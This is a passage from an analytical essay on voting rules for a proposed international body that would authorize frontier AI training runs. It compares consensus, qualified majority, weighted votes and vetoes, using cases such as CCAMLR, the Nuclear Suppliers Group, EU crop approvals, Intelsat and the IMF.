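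Existing organizations provide some support for unanimity. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, reports that in the decades after the Second World War about 35 percent of international organizations decided by unanimity, 45 percent by majority and 20 percent by weighted vote. Smaller organizations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity, and a US–China council would be both small and concerned with security. According to the review, unanimity also leads to high compliance and makes it easier to get states to join. But states may choose unanimity where they already expect to agree, so the rule may explain less of the compliance than it seems to.

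### The cost of delay

Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg tested Buchanan and Tullock's other cost, the cost of deciding, in *Decision Costs in Legislative Bargaining* (2013). In their laboratory experiment, small groups divided a sum of money. A randomly chosen member proposed a split, and everybody voted on it. Some groups needed a majority to pass the proposal, and others needed a unanimous vote. If the proposal failed, the sum shrank and the group tried again.

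First proposals failed more often under unanimity, so those groups lost more money to delay. In a second study, published in 2015, Miller and Vanberg found that larger groups failed more often too. This was partly because more people had to agree, but many participants also rejected any offer below an equal share, and under unanimity one such person can block a proposal.

Everyone in these experiments lost money when the group failed to agree. In a body that authorizes AI development, a member that trails its rivals might gain from every month of delay, since it could use the time to catch up. The other members could not persuade it to agree by pointing to a shared loss, so the laboratory results may understate how long an AI authorization would take.

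In a survey that Forethought summarizes, people working at international organizations tended to think consensus rules made their organizations worse at solving problems.

### Antarctic protected areas

In 2009 CCAMLR committed itself to a system of marine protected areas in the Southern Ocean. It has created two, according to Heath's *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (2026). The first covers waters near the South Orkney Islands. The second, in the Ross Sea, took five years to negotiate.

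The United States and New Zealand each proposed a Ross Sea area in 2011 and merged their plans in 2012. The Taipei Times (2014) reported that China and Russia blocked both this proposal and one for East Antarctica in 2014. The sponsors made significant concessions every year, but Goldsworthy finds that the opponents did not actively seek agreement until 2015. The commission adopted the area in 2016, after US Secretary of State John Kerry became involved. It covers 1.55 million square kilometers and includes zones where some research fishing can continue.

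The commission has not created a protected area since. In 2016 its Scientific Committee agreed that a plan for the Weddell Sea was based on the best available science. Russia responded that members should first agree on what makes a protected area effective and how to measure it. By 2019 only Russia and China still opposed the plan.

By October 2025, after 12 years of revision, 19 of the 27 members were sponsoring the East Antarctic proposal. CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025) says Russia asked the sponsors to split it into three areas, each with its own time limit and monitoring plan, and China called the baseline data inadequate. Most members replied that the rules don't require a full monitoring plan before adoption. Russia and China vetoed that year's proposals, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill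 fishing rules* (2025).

Outsiders can't easily tell whether these objections are sincere, though Goldsworthy links China's opposition most strongly to its present and hoped-for fishing. A government that wanted to stop a rival's training run could similarly ask for one more safety test each year, and some of the tests might be worth doing.

Shortly before the 2026 meeting ended, China appeared to have proposed an Antarctic marine protected area, after a decade of blocking other countries' plans (Walters, 2026, *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*). The talks closed on October 30 without agreement on any new area or on revised krill rules (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). China's power to veto other countries' plans did not enable it to get one of its own adopted.

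Consensus has worked better in CCAMLR when sponsors proposed smaller steps. Members first discussed putting scientific observers on all krill boats in 1998, and the krill-fishing nations said the fishery was too small to need them. The commission later settled on a target of 50 percent coverage. Japan, an early opponent, voluntarily put observers on its own boats, and in 2016 the commission agreed to phase in full coverage by 2021. That is a respectable result for fisheries management, but two decades would be far too long for a decision about frontier AI.

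The rule also lets a member block a finding against itself. In 2020, New Zealand reported that one of its patrol aircraft had seen the Russian vessel *Palmer* apparently fishing in a closed area, about 800 nautical miles from its official position. Russia disputed the evidence, declined to release the ship's tracking data and kept the *Palmer* off the commission's list of illegal fishing vessels. A developer state that had broken the terms of its authorization could do the same, unless the rules barred it from voting on its own case.

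### India and the nuclear suppliers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a closer parallel because it decides by consensus who may buy a dangerous technology. Exporting countries set it up after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Its guidelines allow nuclear sales to most countries only if the buyer opens all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. India would not do this because of its weapons program.

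In 2008 the United States asked the 45-member Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its export rules. A meeting in August failed because several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, wanted conditions, such as an end to nuclear trade if India tested again. The United States lobbied them hard, and on September 5 India publicly restated its moratorium on testing. The group granted the waiver the next day, after the holdouts stopped objecting, which was all that consensus required of them.

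India applied for full membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, China argued that new members should first sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India refuses to do. The group did not admit India at that meeting, and China continued to object in the following years.

Much of the difference probably comes down to who objected. Small states that depend on American goodwill could hold out for only a few weeks in 2008, while China had no such reason to give way in 2016. In an AI body run by consensus, great powers would likely be able to maintain their own vetoes and pressure smaller members into dropping theirs.

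The two decisions also had different consequences. The waiver let India buy reactors and fuel, while membership would have given it a permanent veto, including over the admission of its neighbor Pakistan, which had also applied. Every consensus body gives a veto to each member it adds, so the founders of a two-member AI council would have a strong reason to delay admitting other states.

A veto can also block a decision because of an issue that most members did not come to discuss. NPT review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, and those of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2026 the issue was Iran, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026). An authorizing body could reduce this risk by voting on each project separately, so that a dispute over one training run would not hold up the others.

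## Qualified majority: a rival can block only with allies

Under consensus, any member can stop a project alone, but under a qualified majority it needs allies. In the ten-member body described earlier, a rival facing a seven-vote threshold needs three. Such a rule offers very little to a rival unless it has dependable allies.

### Fewer accidental refusals

A supermajority is a qualified majority well above one half, such as two-thirds or three-quarters. It greatly reduces the risk that one hesitant government sinks a project everyone else accepts. If each of ten members independently consents with probability p, the chance that at least k of them consent is

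P = Σ C(10, i) p<sup>i</sup>(1 − p)<sup>10 − i</sup>, summed from i = k to 10,

where C(10, i) is the number of ways to pick i members out of ten.

| Votes needed | Chance of approval if each consents 90% of the time | If each consents 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | 85% |
| 7 | 99% | 65% |
| 8 | 93% | 38% |
| 9 | 74% | 15% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |

When most members are content, lowering the threshold from ten votes to eight brings nearly all the improvement in the chance of approval, and going down to seven adds only six percentage points. A body that mainly wants to avoid accidental refusals can therefore keep its threshold as high as eight. The choice between eight and seven matters much more on contested projects. At 70 percent consent, requiring seven votes instead of eight raises the chance of approval from 38 to 65 percent.

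### How reliable the allies must be

These figures assume that members decide independently, which allies rarely do. If the rival's three allies always vote with it, the rival has the same veto under the seven-vote rule as it would under consensus. The chance of approval then cannot exceed the chance that the rival consents, however the other six members vote.

An isolated rival is much worse off. Suppose the developer state always supports its own project and each of the other eight members independently opposes it 10 percent of the time. The rival needs three of those eight to join its objection, which happens about 4 percent of the time. In the model used earlier, the rival would give up sabotage only if its objection stopped a project at least 40 percent of the time, so this rival would keep its malware.

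Most cases lie in between. Suppose the rival has three allies, both unaligned members support the project, and the developer state obeys 80 percent of refusals, as before. The rival's objection must then produce a refusal at least half the time. If each ally decides independently whether to back the rival, the threshold determines how often each must do so.

| Votes needed to authorize | Allies the rival needs | How often each ally must back it |
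|---|---|---|
| 7 | All three | 79% |
| 8 | Two of three | 50% |
| 9 | One of three | 21% |
| 10 | None | Does not matter |

The developer state will also try to win over the rival's allies. At a threshold of seven, it needs only one of them, so the rival has to hold all three. The American campaign for India's nuclear waiver in 2008 suggests that allies may not hold out for long, since the small states that objected gave way within weeks. A rival should probably count less on any ally that depends on the developer state for trade or protection. At a threshold of eight, the developer state has to win over two allies, which is harder to do quietly and probably takes more than twice the concessions, because the last holdout can see how badly its vote is needed.

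Admitting new members can also weaken a rival's position, even if the voting rule stays the same. Suppose a body of ten members has a threshold of 70 percent, and four new states join, all friendly to the developer state. A decision now needs ten of fourteen votes, so the blocking minority rises from four to five, and the rival's camp of four can no longer block. A rival that accepts a qualified majority will therefore want a say over admissions, or a rule that sets the blocking minority as a fixed number of states instead of a percentage.

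### Double majorities

Some bodies add a second condition so that one group of members cannot outvote another. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, decisions about the fund that helps developing countries comply can go to a vote if consensus fails. A decision then needs the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, including majorities of both the developing countries and the rest. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, also counts votes by groups of members, called chambers. In the European Union, the second condition is that the states in favor represent a minimum share of the population.

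Since a proposal fails if it misses either condition, a second condition can make blocking easier but never harder. Which members benefit depends on the condition. An authorizing body could, for example, set a separate threshold for the states able to build frontier AI or sabotage it. Suppose four of the ten members qualify: the developer state, one of its allies, the rival and one of the rival's allies. If a project needs seven votes overall and three of those four, the rival can block it with its one capable ally. Under the seven-vote threshold alone, it would need three allies of any kind.

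This puts blocking power where the threats are without naming any state in the treaty. But if only the United States and China qualify, a majority requires both, so each has a veto. Members would also fight over who counts as capable, because admission to the group would be worth more than an ordinary seat.

The remaining six members might ask for a majority of their own group too. That would let three of them stop a project, even though none of them could have sabotaged it.

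### The fear of collusion

States strong enough to stay out may refuse to join under any rule that lets others outvote them. Aarne and Petrie therefore build their main design around a veto, since they expect major states to fear collusion over the rules for AI chips. Each of a few "approvers", which would be major states or blocs, must sign any change to the rules. As an alternative, they consider requiring only k of n votes. States could hold different numbers of votes, and even some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate for a vote.

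They see no clear way to guarantee that rules made by such a vote would be neutral. If a rule needs seven of ten votes to pass, a state would need four votes of its own to protect itself, because with only three, a hostile coalition could still win with the other seven.

Collusion is an even greater danger to the developer state when the vote is on a project, because four votes are enough to refuse its training run, while imposing a new rule on it takes seven. A veto of its own wouldn't help, since a veto can't get a proposal adopted. A developer state that worries about collusion should therefore care more about a low threshold for authorization than about its own power to block, which is the opposite of what a rival wants.

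A state that can't tell whether it would be the one outvoted might still accept a supermajority, and Aarne and Petrie add that it might welcome the power to overrule a member that was concentrating too much power. A rough calculation shows how much the uncertainty matters. Consider the rules that a supermajority would pass but that one member would have vetoed. Suppose a state gains G from each such rule when it is in the majority and loses L when it is the member overruled, which happens with probability m. It prefers the supermajority if

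(1 − m)G > mL.

If ten states are equally likely to be overruled, m is 0.1, and each should accept the rule unless the loss is more than nine times the gain. A state that expects to be overruled 80 percent of the time should accept only if the loss is less than a quarter of the gain.

The United States and China already know that they own most of the chips and models that such rules would restrict, so the argument from uncertainty is weakest for the two states whose consent matters most. It should be stronger for middle powers, and perhaps for rules that take effect many years from now, when the leading states may rank differently.

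Other protections could limit what a state loses when it is outvoted. Aarne and Petrie suggest a baseline ruleset that a chip would revert to if its owner let the current rules expire. The baseline would permit most ordinary uses but not frontier research, so a coalition could not shut down an outvoted state's whole AI industry. They expect that major states would still refuse to risk being excluded indefinitely from frontier research, and that the baseline would be very difficult to build into early versions of the hardware.

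They also discuss limiting what future rules may contain. A ban on rules that favor particular states would address the fear of collusion directly, but nobody knows how to state it precisely enough for a chip to enforce. A ratchet, under which rules could only become looser, would be easier to build. But it would prevent the body from tightening its rules when evidence of a new danger appeared, which is a serious drawback for a safety institution.

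### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The European Union has put contested authorizations to a qualified majority vote for years. A company needs the Union's permission to sell a genetically modified crop there as food or animal feed. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks, the European Commission drafts a decision, and a committee of officials from the member states votes on it.

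Approval requires at least 55 percent of the states, or 15 of 27, representing at least 65 percent of the population. Thirteen states can therefore block a proposal by withholding their support, and so can a group of four or more states with more than 35 percent of the population. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the Union's people but cannot block a proposal by themselves because they are only three states.

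Rejecting a draft also takes a qualified majority, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament opposes import of pesticide tolerant transgenic maize into EU* explains. If neither side reaches one, the committee has delivered "no opinion". According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the Commission may then normally adopt the draft anyway. The exceptions are certain policy areas, laws that forbid it, and cases where a simple majority of the committee's members is opposed. In those cases, the Commission can take the draft to an appeal committee, also made up of member states. If that committee also fails to reach a qualified majority either way, the Commission may adopt the draft.

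The Commission adopted ten decisions on modified food and feed in 2024, and none of them had received a qualified majority for or against in either committee. Three had their first votes in late 2023. The Commission adopted each one between two and four and a half months after its first vote. In the same year, committees dealing with medicines, pesticides, animal health and other matters under the Commission's health and food safety department delivered 1,066 positive opinions. All ten of the department's deadlocks were over modified crops. Committees evidently reach qualified majorities easily on routine business, but they did not reach one either way on these crops.

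The pattern has continued. The appeal committee deadlocked over another authorization in October 2024, and the Commission adopted it on April 9, 2025, according to its reply to Parliament (European Commission, 2025). The Commission argued that it had followed every step the law required and that the decision agreed with the food safety authority's scientific opinion. In 2026, both committees deadlocked over renewing the authorization of a herbicide-tolerant maize. The Commission renewed it on June 29, less than four weeks after the second vote, according to the European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026). Both committees also deadlocked over another maize that spring, according to a separate resolution (European Parliament, 2026).

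Parliament passed 36 nonbinding resolutions against such authorizations in its 2014–2019 term, 38 in the next, and another 24 between November 2024 and April 2026. According to Agence Europe, some members complained that the Commission was authorizing imports that a majority of states had voted against. At the appeal stage, a simple majority against a draft is not enough to stop it.

In July 2026 the European Parliament was still asking for a law to reform the procedure. In 2017 the Commission had proposed a partial remedy, leaving abstentions out of the count in the appeal committee, but it never became law. Abstentions make deadlock much more likely. In a ten-member body with five votes in favor, two against and three abstentions, a project falls short of the seven votes it needs but has 71 percent of the votes cast.

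Opponents of modified crops had enough votes to prevent a qualified majority for approval every time in 2024, but the Commission approved the crops anyway. In the terms of the earlier model, the chance that their objection would stop a product was zero. An AI body with two hostile camps could easily end up in the same position. If authorization and refusal each took seven votes of ten, and each camp had four members, neither camp could win a contested vote even with both unaligned members. Whoever decided after a deadlock would then control contested authorizations, and a rival would give up its threats only if it trusted that official.

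European governments tolerate this partly because they accept EU law as a whole and lose little from any one crop. Some may find it convenient, since the imports continue and the Commission takes the blame. But having voted no would not reassure a state that feared for its survival.

### A minority that can switch off a project

Under a minority stop right, a project can run until some minority of members decides to stop it, rather than needing a majority to permit it. One proposal includes such a right for an international organization that would hold most frontier compute at a few monitored sites. Members would have remote off-switches for the facilities, and roughly 30 percent of members could trigger a shutdown. A project would therefore need the continuing consent of more than 70 percent. The 30 percent figure is illustrative, and the proposal allows for a threshold above one half.

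The low threshold is meant to prevent a coalition from protecting a dangerous project by colluding or declining to act. It would also give small states some real power to intervene, but no single state or handful of states could use the switch alone. The members could use it even against the organization's wishes, which matters if somebody has captured the organization.

In the ten-member body, three members could stop a project. The rival would need two allies to halt a run, but three to block an authorization that requires seven votes. The rival's camp could also halt an authorized run that later produced alarming results. Without this rule, the developer state's camp could prevent that halt.

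But a low stop threshold can let the losing side overturn an authorization vote. If three members can stop a project, a run approved by seven votes to three can be shut down immediately by the three who opposed it, so the developer state needs eight supporters. To avoid this, the number of members needed to stop a project must be at least n − k + 1, the blocking minority for the original vote. With ten members (n) and an authorization threshold of seven (k), that is four. The body should set it lower only if it wants continuing a project to be harder than starting one, perhaps because members learn about a model's dangers only as training proceeds.

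Standing consent is also harder to keep than one-time consent is to obtain. If each of the ten members is content 90 percent of the time, at least eight are content 93 percent of the time. If members reconsidered every month, independently of their earlier opinions, the project would have only a 42 percent chance of lasting a year. Governments change their minds less often than this assumes, so the true figure should be higher. Even so, a developer state that had spent billions on a training run could lose consent if the government changed in any member close to the margin.

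A bloc could also stop projects for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. If all 193 members of the United Nations belonged and had one vote each, 30 percent of the votes would be 58 states. If the 38 founding members of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization voted together, they would need only 20 more. Under the proposal, members would rely on the same sites for their own AI services, so a bloc that shut everything down would lose those services too. That should discourage heavy users of AI from frivolous stoppages, but it would do little to deter states that rarely used AI.

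Under the proposal, the organization would also impose graduated penalties, up to cutting off a state's computing power, and harsher penalties would require broader agreement. A bloc that lacked the votes for the harshest penalty might use the 30 percent switch instead. Capable states would also keep the option of striking the facilities in extreme cases, so the vote would not replace the threat of sabotage. The proposal would place the facilities in remote areas partly for that reason. Because rivals would have both a vote and a threat, the developer state would gain less security by joining.

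Hardware that needs regular renewal raises a similar problem. In the design by Aarne and Petrie, the rules installed on a chip expire after a set period, such as three months, and the chip then locks. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, some fraction of them can extend the old ones. Setting that fraction is difficult. If one signature is enough, a state that has publicly accepted tighter rules could secretly extend the looser ones for its own data centers. If an extension takes a majority of three blocs, any two could refuse to sign and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some might welcome this leverage to obtain more safety or a fairer sharing of benefits, but the two blocs could just as easily use it to demand the third's technology.

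## Weighted votes: why a share of votes is not a share of power

Most of the rules so far gave each member one vote. Giving some members more votes than others may not match a rival's blocking power to its threat, because a member can hold a large share of the votes and still have no power.

### Thirty votes and no power

Suppose A and B have 35 votes each, C has 30, and a proposal needs 67 of the 100 to pass. A and B together have 70 votes, which is enough, but C and either one of them have only 65. C's votes therefore never change the result.

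The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of power. A winning coalition is any group of members with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is critical to it if the coalition would fall short without that member. If η<sub>i</sub> is the number of winning coalitions to which member i is critical, the member's index is

β<sub>i</sub> = η<sub>i</sub> / (η<sub>1</sub> + η<sub>2</sub> + … + η<sub>n</sub>).

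The example has two winning coalitions, A with B and all three together. A and B are critical to both and C to neither, so their indices are 2/4, 2/4 and 0. A different threshold gives different indices, even though nobody's share of votes changes.

| Votes needed | Who can pass a proposal | Index of A | Index of B | Index of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 65 | Any two members | 33% | 33% | 33% |
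| 66 to 70 | A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 71 to 100 | Only all three together | 33% | 33% | 33% |

*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) gives Luxembourg as probably the most famous real case of a member whose vote could never matter. In the early years of what is now the Council of the European Union, West Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority required 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

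The index treats every coalition as equally likely, so it ignores alliances and is a guide only to the power that the rules give a member. Its main alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index, is based on the order in which members join a coalition.

### An American majority

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, contains a detailed plan for weighted votes over AI. It proposes a US-led body that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan is called "Intelsat for AGI", after the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. The body would also authorize other projects, since members would need its approval for any training run of their own above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

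The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be based on equity, or ownership shares in the project. The United States would get 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", which agree not to train frontier models without permission. The body would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

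Most decisions would require a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Its Banzhaf index for these decisions would be 100 percent, and the other 48 percent of the votes could not change the result. This is deliberate. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

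Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block these decisions alone, but would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote to pass one. The other eight founders have 15, which brings the founders' total to 67 percent, a third of a point above the threshold, so together they could pass a decision without anyone else's votes. If China bought all the equity on sale and every country in good standing voted with it, they would have 33 percent, slightly too little to block a decision.

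The second condition requires six of the nine founders, so any four can block. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands could together stop a deployment with 7.5 percent of the votes, while China could not stop one with 23 percent.

The next table gives the Banzhaf index of each group, assuming that China buys everything on sale, the eight smaller founders vote as one bloc, and the countries in good standing vote as another.

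| Group | Share of votes | Simple majority | Two-thirds of votes | Two-thirds of votes and of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| China | 23% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the two-thirds rule alone, the eight smaller founders together have as much power as China, despite having far fewer votes, because the United States needs the support of only China or the eight, not both. The founders' condition removes China's remaining power, leaving it in the same position as member C.

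China would have some influence if the founders split. If the eight founders have equal shares and one opposes a deployment, the other seven have 65.1 percent of the votes and need 1.5 points more. But they could get these from the countries in good standing, so China could block the deployment only if nearly all of those countries joined it.

Companies could also change the balance. If they bought the whole 23 percent and the body counted votes out of the remaining 77, the United States would hold 67.5 percent. It could then pass the two-thirds test alone, and only the founders' condition would restrain it. Forethought does not specify whether votes would be rescaled. Without rescaling, the companies' nonvoting shares would have the same effect as permanent votes against every major decision, and the eight smaller founders could block by withholding their 15 percent. The body would face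 the same question on its first day, before it had sold any equity.

The draft treaty that accompanies the proposal is an even weaker check on the United States. It leaves out the founders' condition, and its list of major decisions omits the approval of members' own training runs, which is the decision a rival would care about most. Read literally, the draft would let the United States authorize an American run, or refuse a German one, by its vote alone. These may be oversights, since Forethought calls the work unfinished and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

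### Benefits in place of a vote

Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the United States would not accept China's inclusion. China could join later, and Forethought keeps Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. If China stayed outside, Forethought would rely on benefits to restrain it. A non-member in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, some of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. To qualify, it must not have trained a frontier model without permission or attacked a member, including by cyberattack. A country that lost good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

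This amounts to giving the rival benefits in exchange for leaving the project alone. In the earlier model, the rival gave up its threats only if its objection stopped a project at least 40 percent of the time. China's objection would almost never stop this project, so China would want benefits worth at least 40 percent of the harm it expected from the project.

That might be enough if China mainly feared missing out on economic growth, since trade and access to the models would make up for some of the loss. The profits would add little. Half of the 10 percent set aside for countries in good standing would be split equally and half by population, so China would get about 0.9 percent of the equity if every country qualified.

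If China feared for its nuclear deterrent, the benefits it is offered would be far too small. The only protection is the promise about sovereignty, which is the kind of promise that Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to resist. The draft treaty also makes a country's good standing a major decision, so the founders could withdraw China's benefits without anyone else's vote. By this test, the proposal does not offer a rival enough for it to give up its threats.

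It does much more for American allies. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers, half of which would be outside the United States. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would take two-thirds of the founders. These controls are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a footnote that the United States might refuse the switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips, with the ability to destroy them.

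Forethought lists sabotage, such as cyberattacks and strikes on data centers, among the threats that might persuade the United States to share control. But control would go to the founders, and the state most able to carry out such threats is not one of them.

### The original Intelsat

The satellite organization Intelsat also began with an American majority. Its 1964 interim agreement gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes and guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American share because the United States had such calls with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

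Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional votes required fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could delay a launch but not prevent it if Canada, Australia and Japan all supported the United States. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

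The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) replaced this arrangement. It still tied votes on the Board of Governors to use of the system, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent, and the other governors shared any excess equally. If the board could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes those supporters had.

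A governor with 40 percent of the votes could block the first route alone, but not the second, so it needed three other governors to block a decision. Four small governors could not block one either, unless they had more than a third of the votes between them. Under Forethought's plan for AGI, by contrast, a major decision must meet both of the plan's conditions, so failing either one blocks it. An authorizing body could copy the second route if it wanted to give large states some protection without letting any of them block alone.

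Every state had one vote in Intelsat's Assembly of Parties, where substantive decisions required two-thirds of those present and voting. The Assembly authorized specialized uses of the satellites, but it could only make recommendations when a member planned a separate satellite system. Intelsat's members never gave it the power to refuse a member's own project, which is the power an AI authorizing body would need most.

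In the 1960s, the United States agreed to give up control later because it wanted a system quickly and expected its technical lead to shrink. Forethought's draft treaty would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But AGI might greatly increase the American lead, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to give up control. Allies who accepted a small share now in return for a better one later would be taking a serious risk.

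### The IMF's 85 percent rule

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has 191 members and lends to countries in financial trouble, a fairly small share of votes can block some decisions. A member's votes depend mainly on its quota, a financial contribution that roughly reflects the size of its economy. The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes, Japan 6.14 percent and China 6.08 percent. Most decisions of the Board of Governors need half of the votes, but amendments and changes to quotas need 85 percent. Any member with more than 15 percent can block these alone, and only the United States has that much.

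Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index of every member at a range of thresholds. At 50 percent, the American index is 23.26 percent, well above the country's share of the votes. At 85 percent, it falls to 2.91 percent, the same as for Japan, China and Germany.

The index is misleading here because it assumes that members decide as if by tossing coins. Coalitions would then rarely reach 85 percent, and those that did would barely get there, so almost any large member could defeat one by leaving. But IMF members usually agree. If all of them support a reform and Japan withdraws, 93.9 percent of the votes remain and the reform passes. If the United States withdraws, only 83.5 percent remain and it fails. A rival deciding whether to accept a voting rule should pay less attention to its index than to whether its share of the votes is larger than 100 percent minus the threshold.

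The United States used this power for five years, holding up a reform that its own government had helped design. In December 2010, the governors approved a package that doubled the IMF's permanent resources and moved more than 6 percent of quota shares to emerging and developing countries. Part of the package had to be accepted by three-fifths of the members with 85 percent of the votes, according to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016). Every other country ratified, according to Montanino's *Here's Why Congress' Decision to Ratify IMF Reform is Important* (2015). The US Congress did not act, as the Center for Global Development's *For the IMF Package in the Omnibus Budget, a Sigh of Relief* (2015) recounts. Congress approved the reform in December 2015, and the package took effect the following month.

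In a similar case, the IMF's governors approved a 50 percent increase in every member's quota in December 2023, which requires the consent of members with 85 percent of total quotas. The US Treasury supports the increase, but Congress left it out of a spending bill passed in March 2026, according to the reporter David Lawder. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026) reports that the IMF later extended the deadline for consent to November 15, 2026.

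In both cases, a legislature with other priorities held the American veto. If an AI authorization needed domestic ratification, a project could wait years for a country whose negotiators had already agreed to it. An authorizing body would do better to let each government's delegate cast a vote that needs no ratification.

The IMF's voting weights have also failed to keep up with the world economy. China's share of world output rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, nearly three times its present share of IMF votes. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that many observers see China's frustration over this as one reason it created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. China has 26.4 percent of the votes there, and the bank's most important decisions require 75 percent, so China has the same kind of veto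 that the United States has at the IMF. A rival with too few votes in an AI body could likewise set up its own, which might authorize projects the first would refuse.

The United States has let its share of the votes in these institutions fall as new countries joined, while making sure it kept its veto. It could accept a smaller share because extra votes give no further blocking power to a state that can already block alone.

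### What the votes could depend on

Lending institutions usually base votes on money, which encourages members to contribute. Blomberg and Broz, whose model Petróczy summarizes, find that rich countries give more to the IMF when their contributions buy control. Basing votes on contributions would suit a body that had to pay for its own data centers. A body that only inspected and authorized other people's projects would need much less money, so selling votes would favor rich states for little return.

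Computing capacity is easier to connect with AI, but using it to weight votes would reward states for buying chips, the race the body is supposed to slow. A developer state with an authorization could also build more data centers, gain votes from them, and use those votes to authorize a larger project. A rival would lose blocking power just as its fears grew. A cap like Intelsat's 40 percent would limit this, as would fixing the weights for several years.

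Weighting votes by population would give more weight to the places where more people would suffer from a disaster, and governments can't easily inflate their populations. But India and China together have slightly more than a third of the world's people, so they could block any decision that needed two-thirds of the vote. The United States, with about 4 percent, would surely refuse such a system.

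Allocating votes by the capacity to disrupt a project best fits the purpose of trading votes for threats, but it is probably the worst basis to write into a treaty. It would reward states for developing malware and missiles, and the body would have no good way to check their claims. Withholding semiconductor equipment is a kind of disruption that avoids these problems, because other states can observe the power to do it fairly easily and using it doesn't involve an attack. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are in Forethought's founding group because the semiconductor supply chain depends on them, and they could slow American AI in this way. But allocating votes by this power would do nothing for a rival whose main leverage is sabotage.

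Negotiators could also set each member's votes by agreement, as European governments did for many years. The fusion energy project ITER, whose members include the United States, China, Russia and India, gives the European Union about 45 percent of the votes and other members about 10 percent each, according to Forethought. The United States and China have therefore accepted weighted votes in a shared technology project, but each can still block the budget and many other decisions, because these require unanimity. Agreed weights prevent states from gaining votes by building more chips or weapons, but they go out of date, as the IMF's have.

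Petróczy points out that a threshold is usually easier to change than the weights. In Forethought's plan, raising the threshold for major decisions from two-thirds to 80 percent would let China block alone if it held all of the 23 percent on sale. The United States would be the only other state with enough votes to block alone. China would need a guarantee that nobody else could buy those shares first, and it would lose its veto if its holding fell to 20 percent.

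## Vetoes for named great powers

A veto is safer when the treaty names the states that hold it, because a veto based on a share of the votes can disappear when the weights change. The other members' votes only count toward a total, so the body can admit new members without adding vetoes, whereas under consensus every new member would get one.

Suppose a body has fifteen members and each independently consents to a project 90 percent of the time. Under consensus, the body approves the project 21 percent of the time. If only five members have a veto and nine votes are enough to approve, that rises to 59 percent.

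### The Security Council's rule

The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favor, with no permanent member voting against. If all five permanent members support a proposal, it still needs the votes of four elected members. Seven elected members can also block a proposal together by withholding their votes, because only eight votes would remain.

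A permanent member of the UN Security Council can abstain without blocking a resolution. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members, but the Council has long treated abstention as compatible with this, and the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1971. Absence doesn't block a resolution either. In June 1950, the Council recommended military help for South Korea while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings.

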